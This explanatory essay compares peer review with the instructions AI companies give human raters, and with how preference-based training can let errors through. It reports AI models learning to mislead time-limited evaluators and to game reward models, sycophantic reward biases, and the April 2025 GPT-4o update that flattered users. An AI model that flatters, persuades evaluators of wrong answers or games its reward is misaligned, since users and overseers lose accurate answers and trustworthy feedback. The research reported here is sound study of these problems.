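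Correcting the paper in public also harmed Wolfe-Simon, who became the target of intense online criticism and withdrew from science. A critical report before publication would have avoided this harm.

### If checking becomes cheap

Much of the argument that review was meant to judge plausibility rests on reviewers' limited time. No editor can expect a volunteer with three hours to compare every number in a paper with every other. AI systems can now do a good deal of this work, and the best of them found most of the errors that researchers planted in recent tests. Market Design's *Peer review isn't sufficient to detect/deter fraud in science* (2026) says "peers aren't detectives", and quotes an article about volunteers who hunt for falsified studies after publication, helped by forensic tools that sometimes use AI. Journals, which now retract about 500 papers a month, could run the same tools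 before they publish.

In the example of 1,000 submissions, suppose an AI check raises the detection rate for visible flaws from 64% to 90%. If every flaw were visible, only 4% of the published papers would be flawed. But if 100 of the 300 flawed papers have flaws that don't show in the manuscript, about 15% of the published papers would still be flawed, and five out of six of those would have a hidden flaw. Better reading would then achieve little more, and the journal would do better to demand the data. A program could quickly find copied blocks of patients like those Carlisle found, though it could not establish that the patients had existed.

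Easier checking changes what journals ought to do more than what reviewers ought to do. An editor who could easily find a contradiction between a table and the text, but doesn't look, can't use volunteers' lack of time or the purpose of refereeing in 1832 as an excuse. Somebody would still have to weigh the objections AI systems raise, because some are false, especially those about mathematics. Reviewers could spend more of their three hours on questions that experts can reasonably dispute, such as whether a missing control matters. It would then be more accurate to say that reviewers judge plausibility, because the journal would be checking for errors separately.

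Nobody can fairly test whether an AI system would have stopped the arsenic paper, because current models were presumably trained on accounts of the retraction. A system that read the supplement might well have flagged the phosphate, but the editors would still have had to take that warning more seriously than three enthusiastic reviews.

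## What are people who rate AI outputs told to judge?

A company that collects people's ratings of AI outputs has much the same options as a journal. It can ask people which output they prefer overall, ask them about accuracy and other qualities separately, or have a person or program check whether an output is correct. In 2022 Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind each published instructions they had given raters. Companies have since published little about what they tell raters, so the evidence for 2025 and 2026 comes largely from leaked documents and interviews.

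Suppose a user gives a chatbot the manuscript of the back-pain trial and asks how well the tablet works. One answer describes the relief as lasting, and another mentions that the doctors followed patients for only four weeks. A rater who reads the manuscript can see which is wrong. The user then uploads the patients' scores and asks for the average in the tablet group. One answer is 40, because it counts the missing scores as zeros, and another is 50, because it leaves them out. The rater would have to open the file to tell which is right.

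### Anthropic's crowdworkers

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai et al., 2022) describes how Anthropic collected preference comparisons from people it hired through the websites Mechanical Turk and Upwork. Workers chatted with a model about any subject. At each turn, they saw two possible replies and picked the more helpful and honest one, and the conversation continued from that reply. In separate conversations, workers tried to provoke the model and picked the more harmful reply.

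The researchers largely let workers use their own intuitions about what was helpful or harmful. They thought human feedback was most valuable where people have complex intuitions that are hard to write down as rules. They also hoped that a large, varied set of opinions would be as useful as a smaller, carefully checked set.

About 20 workers produced roughly 80% of the data. The researchers assessed them mainly on how sophisticated and varied their conversations were, not on the quality of their choices, because they guessed that people who wrote well would also judge well. They later found that workers and researchers had agreed on the better reply only about 63% of the time. That is close to the 61% for conference reviewers comparing two papers, and chance alone would give 50%.

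Anthropic was inconsistent about errors. Its researchers told workers that lying isn't helpful, but they "did not expect crowdworkers to fact-check our models significantly". They noticed that workers often preferred replies containing web addresses that did not work, even though workers could have checked the addresses by clicking on them.

The paper's appendix does include more detailed instructions for workers to fact-check specific claims and be very careful not to reward false ones. In one example, a user asks how to introduce a new dog to a cat, and the model answers with an invented statistic about 70% of pet owners. In another, the model quotes a fare of $317 for a flight, although it has no access to the internet. A worker who knows this can reject the fare without looking anything up, but rejecting the statistic takes either a search or a general distrust of precise numbers, which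 the instructions encourage.

So Anthropic, like many journals, asked for some checking but did not rely on getting it. In the detailed instructions, it also told workers to use their "overall judgment", and workers recorded which of two replies they preferred and how strongly. Nobody could tell from that record whether a worker had checked a fact or simply liked the tone.

The researchers tried having workers review each other's conversations, but the reviewers' agreement was a poor guide to quality, because reviewers often agreed less with workers who discussed difficult topics. A company that paid or dismissed people according to agreement would therefore have discouraged the conversations in which careful judgment mattered most.

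### OpenAI's scores, flags and rankings

OpenAI collected more detail about each output when it trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) describes how contractors, called labellers, gave each output an overall score from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether it followed the instruction, contained violence or gave harmful advice. They then ranked all the outputs for the same request from best to worst, with ties allowed.

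The reward model learned from the labellers' rankings. Ranking four outputs produced up to six comparisons, and ranking nine produced up to 36. A labeller who doubted an output's accuracy could give it a lower score, but the doubt affected the reward model only if it also changed the output's rank. A journal editor, by contrast, can read a reviewer's comments as well as the recommendation.

None of the eight yes-or-no questions on the rating screen that OpenAI published asks whether a statement is false. OpenAI did have labellers mark invented details in tasks such as summarising, where they could compare the output with the text the user had supplied. A careful reader can find such errors without outside help.

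The written instructions for OpenAI's final evaluations defined a truthful output as one that contains accurate information and does not mislead. For most tasks, they ranked truthfulness and harmlessness above helpfulness. A labeller could prefer a less truthful output only if it was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and not about a high-stakes matter such as medical advice. Under these rules, labellers should rate the answer that promises lasting relief from back pain lower, even if it is friendlier and better organised.

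But when labellers produced the training data, OpenAI had told them to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness. It therefore evaluated InstructGPT by a different order of priorities from the one used in training. The researchers disclosed this and were looking for ways to give truthfulness and harmlessness more weight during training, perhaps by teaching the model to refuse some requests, though they worried that it would then refuse harmless ones too.

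The instructions advised labellers to settle borderline cases by imagining which output they would rather receive from a customer assistant, and otherwise to use their best judgment. They gave no procedure for checking facts. OpenAI had chosen the labellers for how well they recognised sensitive content, how often they agreed with its researchers' rankings, and how well they answered delicate requests. It did not list skill at finding factual errors among its criteria. Labellers could skip a task using a button on the screen.

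### DeepMind's plausible and supported answers

DeepMind came closest to asking raters to verify something. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick et al., 2022) describes GopherCite, a system trained to answer questions and quote a document as evidence. Raters saw two answers with their quotations, judged whether each answer was plausible and supported by its quotation, and then chose the answer they preferred.

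DeepMind used "plausible" to mean only that the answer was a reasonable reply in a conversation. This is a much weaker test than a reviewer's judgment of plausibility, since a coherent answer on the right subject could pass even if it was false. The test for "supported" was stricter, because the quotation alone had to convince the rater that the whole answer was true. DeepMind told raters to prefer an answer if it was the only one that passed both tests. Otherwise they could favour answers that were more helpful, quicker to read or written in more natural English.

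DeepMind told raters not to use Google or other outside tools and to assume that Wikipedia was always correct. It also hid the pages' addresses so that raters would judge each quotation on its own. They checked the answer against the quotation, much as a data editor checks a paper's tables against its data, but the source could still be wrong.

The researchers tested GopherCite on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and found that training on supported answers had not made the system more truthful. One reason was that a quotation can support a false answer, for instance if it comes from a document about a fictional world.

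DeepMind changed the raters' task according to what it wanted to measure. To compare GopherCite with people who answer questions on Reddit, it dropped the question about support and told raters not to visit the pages that the answers cited. It also listed being convincing among the qualities of a better answer, which is risky if a false answer can be convincing. For TruthfulQA, it gave raters a list of trusted correct answers and examples of incorrect ones, and asked whether each new answer was truthful. With an answer key, a rater who knows nothing about the subject can catch an error that an expert might overlook when choosing the more convincing of two answers.

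DeepMind was also stricter than Anthropic in choosing raters. It admitted people to its main pool only if they agreed with the researchers' judgments at least 85% of the time, and 24 of the first 100 candidates qualified. High agreement shows that raters understood the task as the researchers did, but not that either group could recognise a false answer.

### How long raters have, and what they may look up

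In 2023, some of the contractors rating answers from Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, had as little as three minutes per task. Popular Science's *Google's AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and 'scared'* quotes their guidelines, drawing on documents that Bloomberg had obtained. The guidelines let raters rely on current knowledge or a quick web search and told them "You do not need to perform a rigorous fact check", an instruction that few journals have given peer reviewers so plainly.

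Raters for Bard's successor, Gemini, had longer, but one told the Guardian that her limit for each task had fallen from 30 minutes to 15. In that time she had to read, fact-check and rate about 500 words per response. The sociologist Antonio Casilli reproduced the article in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (2025). If a task contains two such responses and she reads 250 words a minute, reading takes four minutes. The remaining 11 would give her 33 seconds for each of 20 factual claims. She could look up the year a treaty was signed in that time, but could hardly work out whether a spreadsheet has zeros where scores are missing.

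Google also limited raters' freedom to decline work they did not understand. Until December 2024, contractors at Hitachi-owned GlobalLogic could skip a prompt that fell far outside their expertise. *new google policy instructs geminis fact checkers to act outside their expertise* (2024) reports that they lost this option, although their job included rating responses for correctness. According to Kowatek's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, the new guidance told them to rate the parts they understood and note that they lacked knowledge of the area. They could still skip a prompt if much of the information was missing or the content was harmful.

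The note is a sensible idea, much like COPE's advice to reviewers who have assessed only part of a manuscript. But Google has not made public whether it sends these prompts to a specialist, gives the ratings less weight or ignores the notes.

In Futurism's *AI Grunt Work*, a Google spokesperson said that raters' feedback helps the company measure its systems but does not directly affect its algorithms or models. If so, a mistake by one of these raters would distort Google's measurements of Gemini without directly training Gemini to repeat it. The mistake could still affect Gemini indirectly, because engineers presumably use the measurements to decide what to change. Documents that WIRED saw, which Slashdot summarised in September 2025, also suggest that GlobalLogic was using human ratings to train a system that would rate responses automatically. Raters' judgments could therefore continue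 to influence ratings after their jobs end.

GlobalLogic required a master's degree or a doctorate for its "super rater" programme, and many members were writers, teachers and people from creative fields. A doctorate in literature helps a rater judge an essay, but not an answer about drug doses. Google does not say how many people do this work. The Nation (2025) printed an estimate of up to 12,000, from someone who had been working with GlobalLogic's raters.

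### OpenAI's raters in 2026

A leaked OpenAI guide gives a rare view of current instructions. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), a report for the news site 404 Media, describes hundreds of contractors who read real conversations between users and ChatGPT. They summarise what each user seems to want, then rate and criticise several possible responses. According to the guide, an excellent response shows an understanding of the user's intent, gives "helpful and accurate assistance", and is clear, natural and appropriately warm.

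Accuracy is explicitly part of the job, alongside tone and style. Cox quotes no passage that explains how contractors should check it or whether it gets a separate score. Other documents show that OpenAI was using the project to make ChatGPT flatter users less and stop presenting itself as human. Contractors can judge both from the conversation alone. Writing a summary first is a useful precaution, because someone who has misunderstood the request can't rate the responses properly.

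Some contractors review the work of other contractors, and the published extracts from their instructions are about catching people who have secretly used AI. In *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (2026), Cox describes signs such as repeating certain words or finishing very quickly. The reviewers may not use AI either, even for translation or grammar. According to one internal document, OpenAI's rating projects can involve more than ten thousand contractors.

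The ban makes sense if OpenAI wants independent human opinions, but it also deprives raters of a quick way to check a calculation or find a contradiction, both of which AI systems have become good at. None of the reporting on OpenAI's or Google's raters shows whether they may run the code in an answer.

Instructions also show only what a company wanted raters to do. One contractor who had worked for several AI companies told Cox about choosing responses at random or deliberately picking the worst. This is one anonymous person's account, and other raters may outvote someone who does this. But a company that collects only preferences would struggle to tell such a choice from an honest difference in taste.

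Public datasets come with a fuller account of how their makers collected preferences. For HelpSteer3-Preference, which the chip company NVIDIA released in 2025, annotators compared more than 40,000 pairs of responses on a scale from −3 to 3 and explained their choices. NVIDIA recruited specialists for the prompts about science and programming. Readers can see from the explanations why an annotator preferred a response, but the score is still an overall judgment.

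### Expert rubrics

Some developers ask experts to decide in advance what a good answer must contain and to list these criteria in a rubric. In May 2025, OpenAI released HealthBench, a test of how well AI models answer health questions. It recruited 262 doctors, who wrote rubrics for 5,000 conversations. Each criterion describes something an answer should or should not include, and is worth between −10 and 10 points. An AI model then reads each answer and decides which criteria the answer meets.

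For the question about the back-pain tablet, a doctor might give 7 points for saying that the trial lasted four weeks, 3 for advising the patient to tell a doctor about other medicines, and −6 for suggesting that the tablet is safe in pregnancy. An answer that does all three gets (7 + 3 − 6) / 10, or 40%. A rater choosing between two answers might have forgiven the remark about pregnancy because the rest was clear, but with the rubric the answer loses 6 points for it however well it reads.

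The doctor has done the difficult thinking beforehand, so the grader needs less medical knowledge. OpenAI found that its AI grader agreed with doctors about as often as doctors agreed with each other. But an answer loses points for an error only if a criterion covers it. An answer that invents a maximum daily dose may keep its full score if no criterion mentions doses. The medical planted-error trials had the same weakness.

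Researchers have used rubrics to train models as well as to evaluate them, as HealthBench does. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), Anisha Gunjal and colleagues at Scale AI used rubric scores as the reward for training a model to answer medical and scientific questions. They had AI models write the rubrics using reference answers, which costs much less than hiring doctors. A mistake in a reference answer could then pass into the rubric and then into training.

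Replacing human raters with an AI model does not by itself mean that answers are checked for errors. AI graders can also work without a rubric, and their instructions may be as loose as a human rater's. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), a paper on more efficient ways to run RLHF, prints the prompts used for an AI judge. One tells the judge to use its "overall judgement" about whether a response is harmful. Another asks it to predict which of two answers Reddit readers would upvote, and explains that people often upvote answers for being helpful, relevant, interesting or entertaining, a list that does not include correctness.

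### Answers that a program can check

Developers can score a model's output on some tasks without asking for anyone's opinion. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published a paper on DeepSeek-R1, a model it had trained to reason through difficult problems. For mathematics, the model wrote its final answer in a set format and a program compared it with the known answer. For programming, the developers ran the model's code against prepared tests. The model earned a reward for getting the right result, regardless of whether people would have liked its explanation.

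DeepSeek avoided reward models for these problems because a model trained against one for long enough can learn to score well without doing the task properly. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, had described a similar method in its November 2024 paper on the Tülu 3 models and named it reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The method covered mathematics and instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum number of words.

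These checks meet the definition of verification, but each covers only part of an output. A model can reach the right number by faulty reasoning, and code can pass every test and still fail on an input that nobody tried. DeepSeek acknowledged the problem of faulty reasoning in its November 2025 paper on DeepSeekMath-V2, and trained a separate model to examine whole proofs. DeepMind took a stricter approach with AlphaProof, which writes its proofs in Lean so that a program checks every step.

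Somebody also has to supply the right answer. If the person who prepared the back-pain question had used the authors' faulty code, the stored answer would be 40, and the program would reward every response of 40 and penalise every correct response of 50. People can still introduce errors under this system, but they do so when they write questions, answers and tests. Developers can at least recheck a stored answer once and use it many times, whereas they would have to recheck raters' choices one by one.

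Even companies that rely heavily on automatic checks still use preferences. DeepSeek trained R1 to reason on problems with checkable answers, but used reward models for helpfulness and safety on general requests. For helpfulness, it had another of its models choose the better of two answers. Tülu 3's developers also trained it on preferences before applying verifiable rewards. In September 2026, OpenAI was still paying people to rate ordinary conversations.

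### Which tasks get which kind of judgment

Developers tend to choose a method according to whether they can define a correct answer.

| What the developer collects | Typical tasks | Is anyone asked to verify? |
|---|---|---|
| Overall preference | Conversation, advice, writing and tone | Usually not. Some instructions ask for fact-checking, but raters have little time and may lack the expertise. |
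| Separate criteria | Health questions, answers with quotations, checks for harmful content | Partly. A person or an AI model compares the output with a quotation or a rubric. |
| Verification | Mathematics with known answers, code with tests, formal proofs, rules about length or format | Yes, but a program usually does it. |

Some methods fall between these groups. InstructGPT's labellers answered separate questions about each output, but OpenAI trained the reward model on their overall rankings. GopherCite's raters checked answers against quotations and then said which they preferred, and DeepMind trained its reward model to predict both judgments. Project Lily may belong in either of the first two rows, depending on whether OpenAI records accuracy separately.

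Companies do, therefore, sometimes ask raters to look for errors. Anthropic asked its raters to do so in 2022, Google's raters say that fact-checking is part of their work, and OpenAI's guide requires accurate answers. Like most journals, these companies want errors to count against the work but don't organise the job so that people can verify the work. The clearest exception is the 2023 guidelines for Bard, which openly excused raters from rigorous checking.

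OpenAI, Google and Anthropic do not publish their current instructions for chatbot raters. Anthropic confirmed to 404 Media that it uses human review to improve its models, but its 2022 paper is a poor guide to what it asks raters to do now. The three companies also do not say how much of a model's training comes from preferences, rubrics and automatic checks. A user who asks a chatbot to average a column of pain scores cannot tell whether it learned such tasks from a program that checked the number or from a rater who liked the explanation.

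## Do overall ratings of AI outputs let errors through?

A rater who picks the better of two answers may weigh accuracy, clarity and tone, but the company often records only the pick. Suppose raters compare two answers to the question about the tablet group's average pain score. Answer A is one plain sentence with the correct figure, 50. Answer B gives the wrong figure, 40, but has a neat table and a friendly explanation. Raters will probably pick B unless they open the spreadsheet and notice that B counted missing scores as zeros.

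### From a missed error to a reward

Engineers usually fit a reward model to such picks with a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each output a score, *r*, and turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

If two answers have equal scores, each wins half the time. An answer that scores 1 point higher than the other wins 73% of comparisons.

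Suppose A, the correct answer, leads by 1 point with raters who notice the zeros and trails by 1 point with those who don't. A would win 73% of comparisons if every rater noticed and 27% if none did. If 30% notice, A wins 0.3 × 73% + 0.7 × 27%, or about 41%. With these margins, A wins most comparisons only if more than half of raters notice the error.

The reward model learns only from which output raters chose. To reproduce A's 41% win rate, it has to score A about 0.37 points below B. It would learn the same gap if raters had known about the zeros and still slightly preferred B.

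Training can then greatly amplify this slight lean. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses an idealised version of RLHF in which training multiplies each output's probability by exp(β*r*) and rescales the results to add up to 1. β measures how hard training pushes towards high scores. A model that started out giving A and B equally often would give the correct answer 41% of the time at β = 1, 13% at β = 5 and 2% at β = 10.

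A model that already gives the right answer almost every time loses less accuracy. If it initially gave B only 1% of the time, β = 5 would raise that to about 6%. The risk is greatest on questions where the model's answers vary, and raters will often find those questions hard too.

### What raters overlook

The 30% in this example is invented. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) measured how much real factual errors affect an overall score. One group of online workers marked 900 texts, most of them written by AI models, for ten kinds of error. A second group scored the same texts from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. Refusing to answer lowered the score most. Factual errors and statements that misrepresented the text a user had supplied also lowered it, but by much less.

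In a second experiment, the researchers secretly told the models to answer either authoritatively or cautiously. The researchers also marked 300 examples for each kind of error and compared the workers' marks with their own. Workers generally reported too few factual errors, and the shortfall was larger for assertive answers than for cautious ones. The researchers' marks are an imperfect standard, since they knew what they were testing for. But they had asked the workers directly whether the text was factually wrong, so asking about accuracy separately doesn't stop a confident tone from hiding errors.

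A general impression can also affect judgments of accuracy. Workers marked an answer as less factual when it answered a different question, although the researchers had told them to judge the facts in absolute terms. They seem to have decided that the answer was bad and then found errors to match, much as the orthopaedic reviewers found more errors in a paper whose treatment had not worked.

The models in these experiments are now old, but newer studies have found similar problems. *Search Arena* and *SciArena* both collected votes on pairs of AI answers that cited sources. In *Search Arena* (2025), irrelevant citations helped an answer win almost as much as citations that supported its claims (coefficients of 0.27 and 0.29), and citations that contradicted them made no significant difference. In *SciArena* (2025), where researchers voted on answers about the scientific literature, supporting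 citations helped and irrelevant ones hurt. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that people also penalise answers whose in-text citations don't match the reference list.

These results are consistent with each other if raters penalize the errors they can see. Anyone can spot a missing reference by reading to the end of the answer. To discover that a source doesn't support a claim, a rater usually has to open the source or already know the field, and researchers are more likely to do one or the other. The Monday-and-Wednesday rule and the zeros in the spreadsheet differ in the same way.

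*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) describes a check of 50 conversations in which users had chosen between AI responses. Only 12 of the responses that the researchers examined made factual claims, and nine of those contained at least one error. Most errors were plausible, such as a slightly wrong number or an invented book by a real author. In two cases, the user had picked the response with the most errors. The sample is too small to show how often this happens, and paid raters may be more careful than ordinary users. One user rejected accurate replies about COVID vaccines as propaganda, and checking facts would not have changed that choice.

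Some preferences are also very weak. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 people to choose between AI responses and then justify their choices. In 200 cases, they were secretly shown the response they had rejected when asked to justify their choice. Participants did not report 91% of these swaps. One praised the swapped response as "specific and accurate" although it described Lucifer as a planet. No company swaps responses like this, so the 91% does not estimate how many labels are wrong. Some participants may also have noticed without saying so. But people who will defend either answer probably have not checked which one is right.

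### Bugs planted in code

OpenAI has run an experiment much like the planted-error trials at medical journals. For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and to describe each bug. Other contractors then reviewed the altered code, as did ChatGPT and CriticGPT, a GPT-4-family model the researchers had trained to criticise answers.

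The human reviewers came from the pool that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT. They had a median of five years' Python programming experience and took a median of about 50 minutes per review. They could run the code, consult manuals and decline tasks. Both AI systems still caught far more of the bugs than the reviewers did. The contractors who planted the bugs had tried to choose ones that an AI critic would sometimes miss, which should, if anything, have helped the human reviewers.

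These reviewers knew that their job was to find faults, so a lack of instructions cannot explain why they missed bugs. McAleese and colleagues thought the reviewers missed them mainly because they wrote short reviews, and then because they didn't know particular software libraries well enough and some bugs were difficult. McAleese and colleagues also said that better human reviewers surely exist. But OpenAI was using the judgments of people like these.

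The researchers also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a rater had called "flawless", most of which was not code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer alongside the criticism. In 24% of these cases, the contractor agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When second raters re-examined "flawless" answers without any criticism, they gave similarly poor ratings only 6% of the time. The two figures are not directly comparable because the 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem. Even so, CriticGPT helped people find serious faults that the first rater had missed.

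CriticGPT also reported nonexistent bugs more often than people did. Contractors who worked with it wrote more thorough reviews than contractors working alone, and made fewer false complaints than CriticGPT alone. McAleese and colleagues did not test whether a model trained on the improved reviews would write better code.

The tests on scientific papers showed that newer AI systems are much better at finding errors, but they can still miss an error that depends on outside knowledge. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) tested AI reviewers on functions that were wrong only because they broke a field's conventions, such as one that divided an insurance premium by 365 days instead of the actual length of the period. The reviewers caught between 0% and 100% of the errors, depending on the field and the model, though these percentages are rough because each experiment had only five functions.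 A human rater who did not know the convention would also have missed the bug, so adding a second reviewer, human or AI, helps only if that reviewer knows more than the first.

### Does training teach models to be convincing?

A reward model that favours persuasive errors could make a model less truthful, as well as preserving the mistakes it already makes. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) warned that if people often reward answers because of their own false beliefs, a model could learn to be as convincing as possible instead of truthful.

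Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with human evaluators. They trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. Evaluators judged each model's outputs from before and after RLHF without knowing which were which. The evaluators had three minutes for each question and ten for each program, and earned more for correct judgments.

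RLHF barely improved the models' accuracy, but evaluators approved of their outputs more often. They also accepted more of the wrong ones:

| Task | What RLHF rewarded | Wrong outputs approved before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a passage | Arguments that people had judged correct on the same task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions about a passage | Answers that users of a public chatbot site would prefer | 46.7% | 70.2% |
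| Programming | Passing the two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training, the question-answering model invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the few simple tests that evaluators tried.

The evaluators judged correctness rather than preference, but they had little chance of verifying the answers about passages. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or very roughly 3,800 words, which would take 15 minutes to read at 250 words a minute. A model that learns to persuade people who have three minutes might not persuade them if they had an hour.

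In a later critique, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts), Lukas Fluri, Aaryan Chandna and Micah Carroll examined the experiment's code and found a more serious problem. The experiment had cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable, and the reward models received no passage at all. The model being trained usually could not work out the right answer, and the reward model could not recognise it, so sounding persuasive was almost the only way to get a higher score.

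The critics reran the version that used chatbot users' preferences, this time with the full passages, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. They had also switched to a newer model and prompted it to reason before answering. When they cut the passages again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. The missing text therefore explains why the model could not learn to answer correctly, but probably not everything that went wrong in the original experiment.

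Wen and colleagues told the critics that they had withheld the passage from the reward model on purpose, because people with little time can't check a long source either. This is true of some rating jobs, but the paper did not mention it, and it does not explain why the model being trained was given so little of the passage. The critics did not repeat the human evaluation or retrain the programming model, although they found that about a third of the programming problems had also lost text. The paper is now weak evidence that ordinary RLHF makes models misleading. Together with the critique, it is better evidence that rewards based on people's preferences can improve accuracy when the reward model and the model being trained both have the evidence, but may encourage persuasion otherwise.

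Other work independently supports the concern. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that two Llama models became more indifferent to the truth after RLHF. In *One Bias After Another* (2026), Fein, Lamparth and colleagues tested five high-quality reward models, including the best available, and found that they still had biases involving length, overconfidence and sycophancy (agreeing with users even when they are wrong). The researchers reduced some simpler biases by adjusting the reward model afterwards, with little extra data.

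Shapira and colleagues measured sycophancy with factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they collected 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. The corrections had the higher average score on most questions, but the agreeing responses scored higher on roughly 30% to 40%. When the researchers generated several responses and kept the highest-scoring one, generating more responses increased agreement on the questions where agreement scored higher and reduced it on the others. Training a model to maximize such scores can therefore make it more or less truthful, depending on which kind of response scores higher.

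### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, on 24 and 25 April 2025. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April.

OpenAI explained what had happened in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company trains models on several reward signals for whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It did not publish an experiment that separated the effects of the changes.

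Before the release, the model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and sided with the users over the testers. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to block future releases over such problems even when the numbers looked good.

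The thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings came from ordinary users, who had no instructions and had often asked for advice about their own lives. Paid raters have less reason to enjoy flattery because they are judging other people's conversations. The update is therefore poor evidence about how paid raters behave, but it shows how a measure of approval can mislead a company when it becomes a training target. The users who tried the model did like it, but OpenAI was wrong to treat that as good evidence that the model was ready for release.

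### Does the journal defence transfer?

Defenders of peer review say that reviewers never promised to verify results. The same is sometimes true of raters, although Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have all asked raters to do at least some checking. A rater whose instructions don't mention opening the spreadsheet has done nothing wrong by picking the friendly answer of 40. The excuse is weaker when the error is easy to see, like the claim of lasting relief.

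This defence may excuse the raters, but not the company that chose to train on their preferences. An editor can still reject a paper after a favourable review, whereas the company trains on the label. If most raters pick 40, training rewards the model for counting missing scores as zeros, even if it was reasonable for the raters not to check.

Companies have a good reason to collect people's preferences about chatbot answers, but it doesn't justify letting those preferences decide whether an average is 40 or 50. Most of the exchanges examined for *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* concerned recommendations, feelings or opinions, not facts. No program can decide whether a condolence message is too stiff, and the person who would receive it is a better judge than a panel of fact-checkers. But one conversation can need both kinds of judgment. Someone who asks about a frightening diagnosis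 wants a kind answer and also needs the survival rate to be right.

Another reply is that noise in individual labels averages out over a large number of them, which is true of random slips but not of errors that most raters miss. Suppose every rater notices the zeros, but 20% of them click the wrong button. The correct answer still wins 64% of comparisons, and a majority of 101 raters would choose it more than 99% of the time. In the original example, where only 30% notice the zeros, a majority of 101 raters would choose the correct answer about 3% of the time, and collecting more labels would make the company more confident in the wrong answer.

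If three raters vote on A and B, the correct answer wins only 36% of the time, which is worse than asking one rater. A rater who opened the spreadsheet would have the most useful information of the three, but can't share it by only picking A or B. In peer review, by contrast, one reviewer's convincing report of an error can be enough for an editor.

Experiments on damaged labels show the same contrast. Wu swapped the winner and loser in some existing preference comparisons and trained reward models on the result. Halving the average gap between good and bad answers took random swaps of between a sixth and a third of the labels. But when Wu swapped the 30% of pairs with the closest scores, the gap nearly vanished. A dull correct answer and an attractive wrong one could easily be a close pair. Developers might not notice the damage, because swapping 10% of labels at random lowered the reward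 model's score on the usual accuracy test by only 0.9 percentage points.

Agreement among raters does not show that their ratings are correct either. *JABER* (2026) points out that judges may agree because a label is right or because they share a bias, and proposes a method for deciding whether to collect more judgments while keeping both explanations open. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the possibility that working conditions distort many raters' choices in the same direction. Raters who are all short of time, for example, will probably skip the same slow checks. *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment* (Gaikwad, 2025) shows mathematically that if a developer can identify the questions on which feedback is biased, concentrating on those questions can bring the resulting loss below any chosen level.

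Companies' best reply is that other checks catch what raters miss, and this reply has become stronger since 2024. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that AI models are more reliable than human annotators at choosing between answers to mathematics and coding questions. If a company uses AI models, rubrics or programs to decide which answer is correct, and raters to decide which correct answer is clearer, a rater who overlooks an error does little harm.

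The GPT-4o update shows that several checks are not enough, since a new signal can outweigh the others. Checks can also miss the same errors that raters miss. For example, an AI judge trained on human preferences may overrate confident-sounding answers as much as people do.

Another option is to ask raters to verify the facts in an answer. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), raters judged answers one sentence at a time and could call a sentence accurate only if every factual claim in it was accurate. They could search the web or, in some cases, consult an AI assistant. They could also say they were unable to judge a sentence, which a forced choice between two answers does not allow.

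Such instructions work only if raters can follow them without losing too much time or pay. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) describes an experiment in which people checked labels suggested by an AI system. When they had to supply a correction for every label they marked as wrong, they made fewer corrections and left more errors uncorrected. A company that pays by the task and asks for an explanation of every error gives its raters a reason not to report errors.
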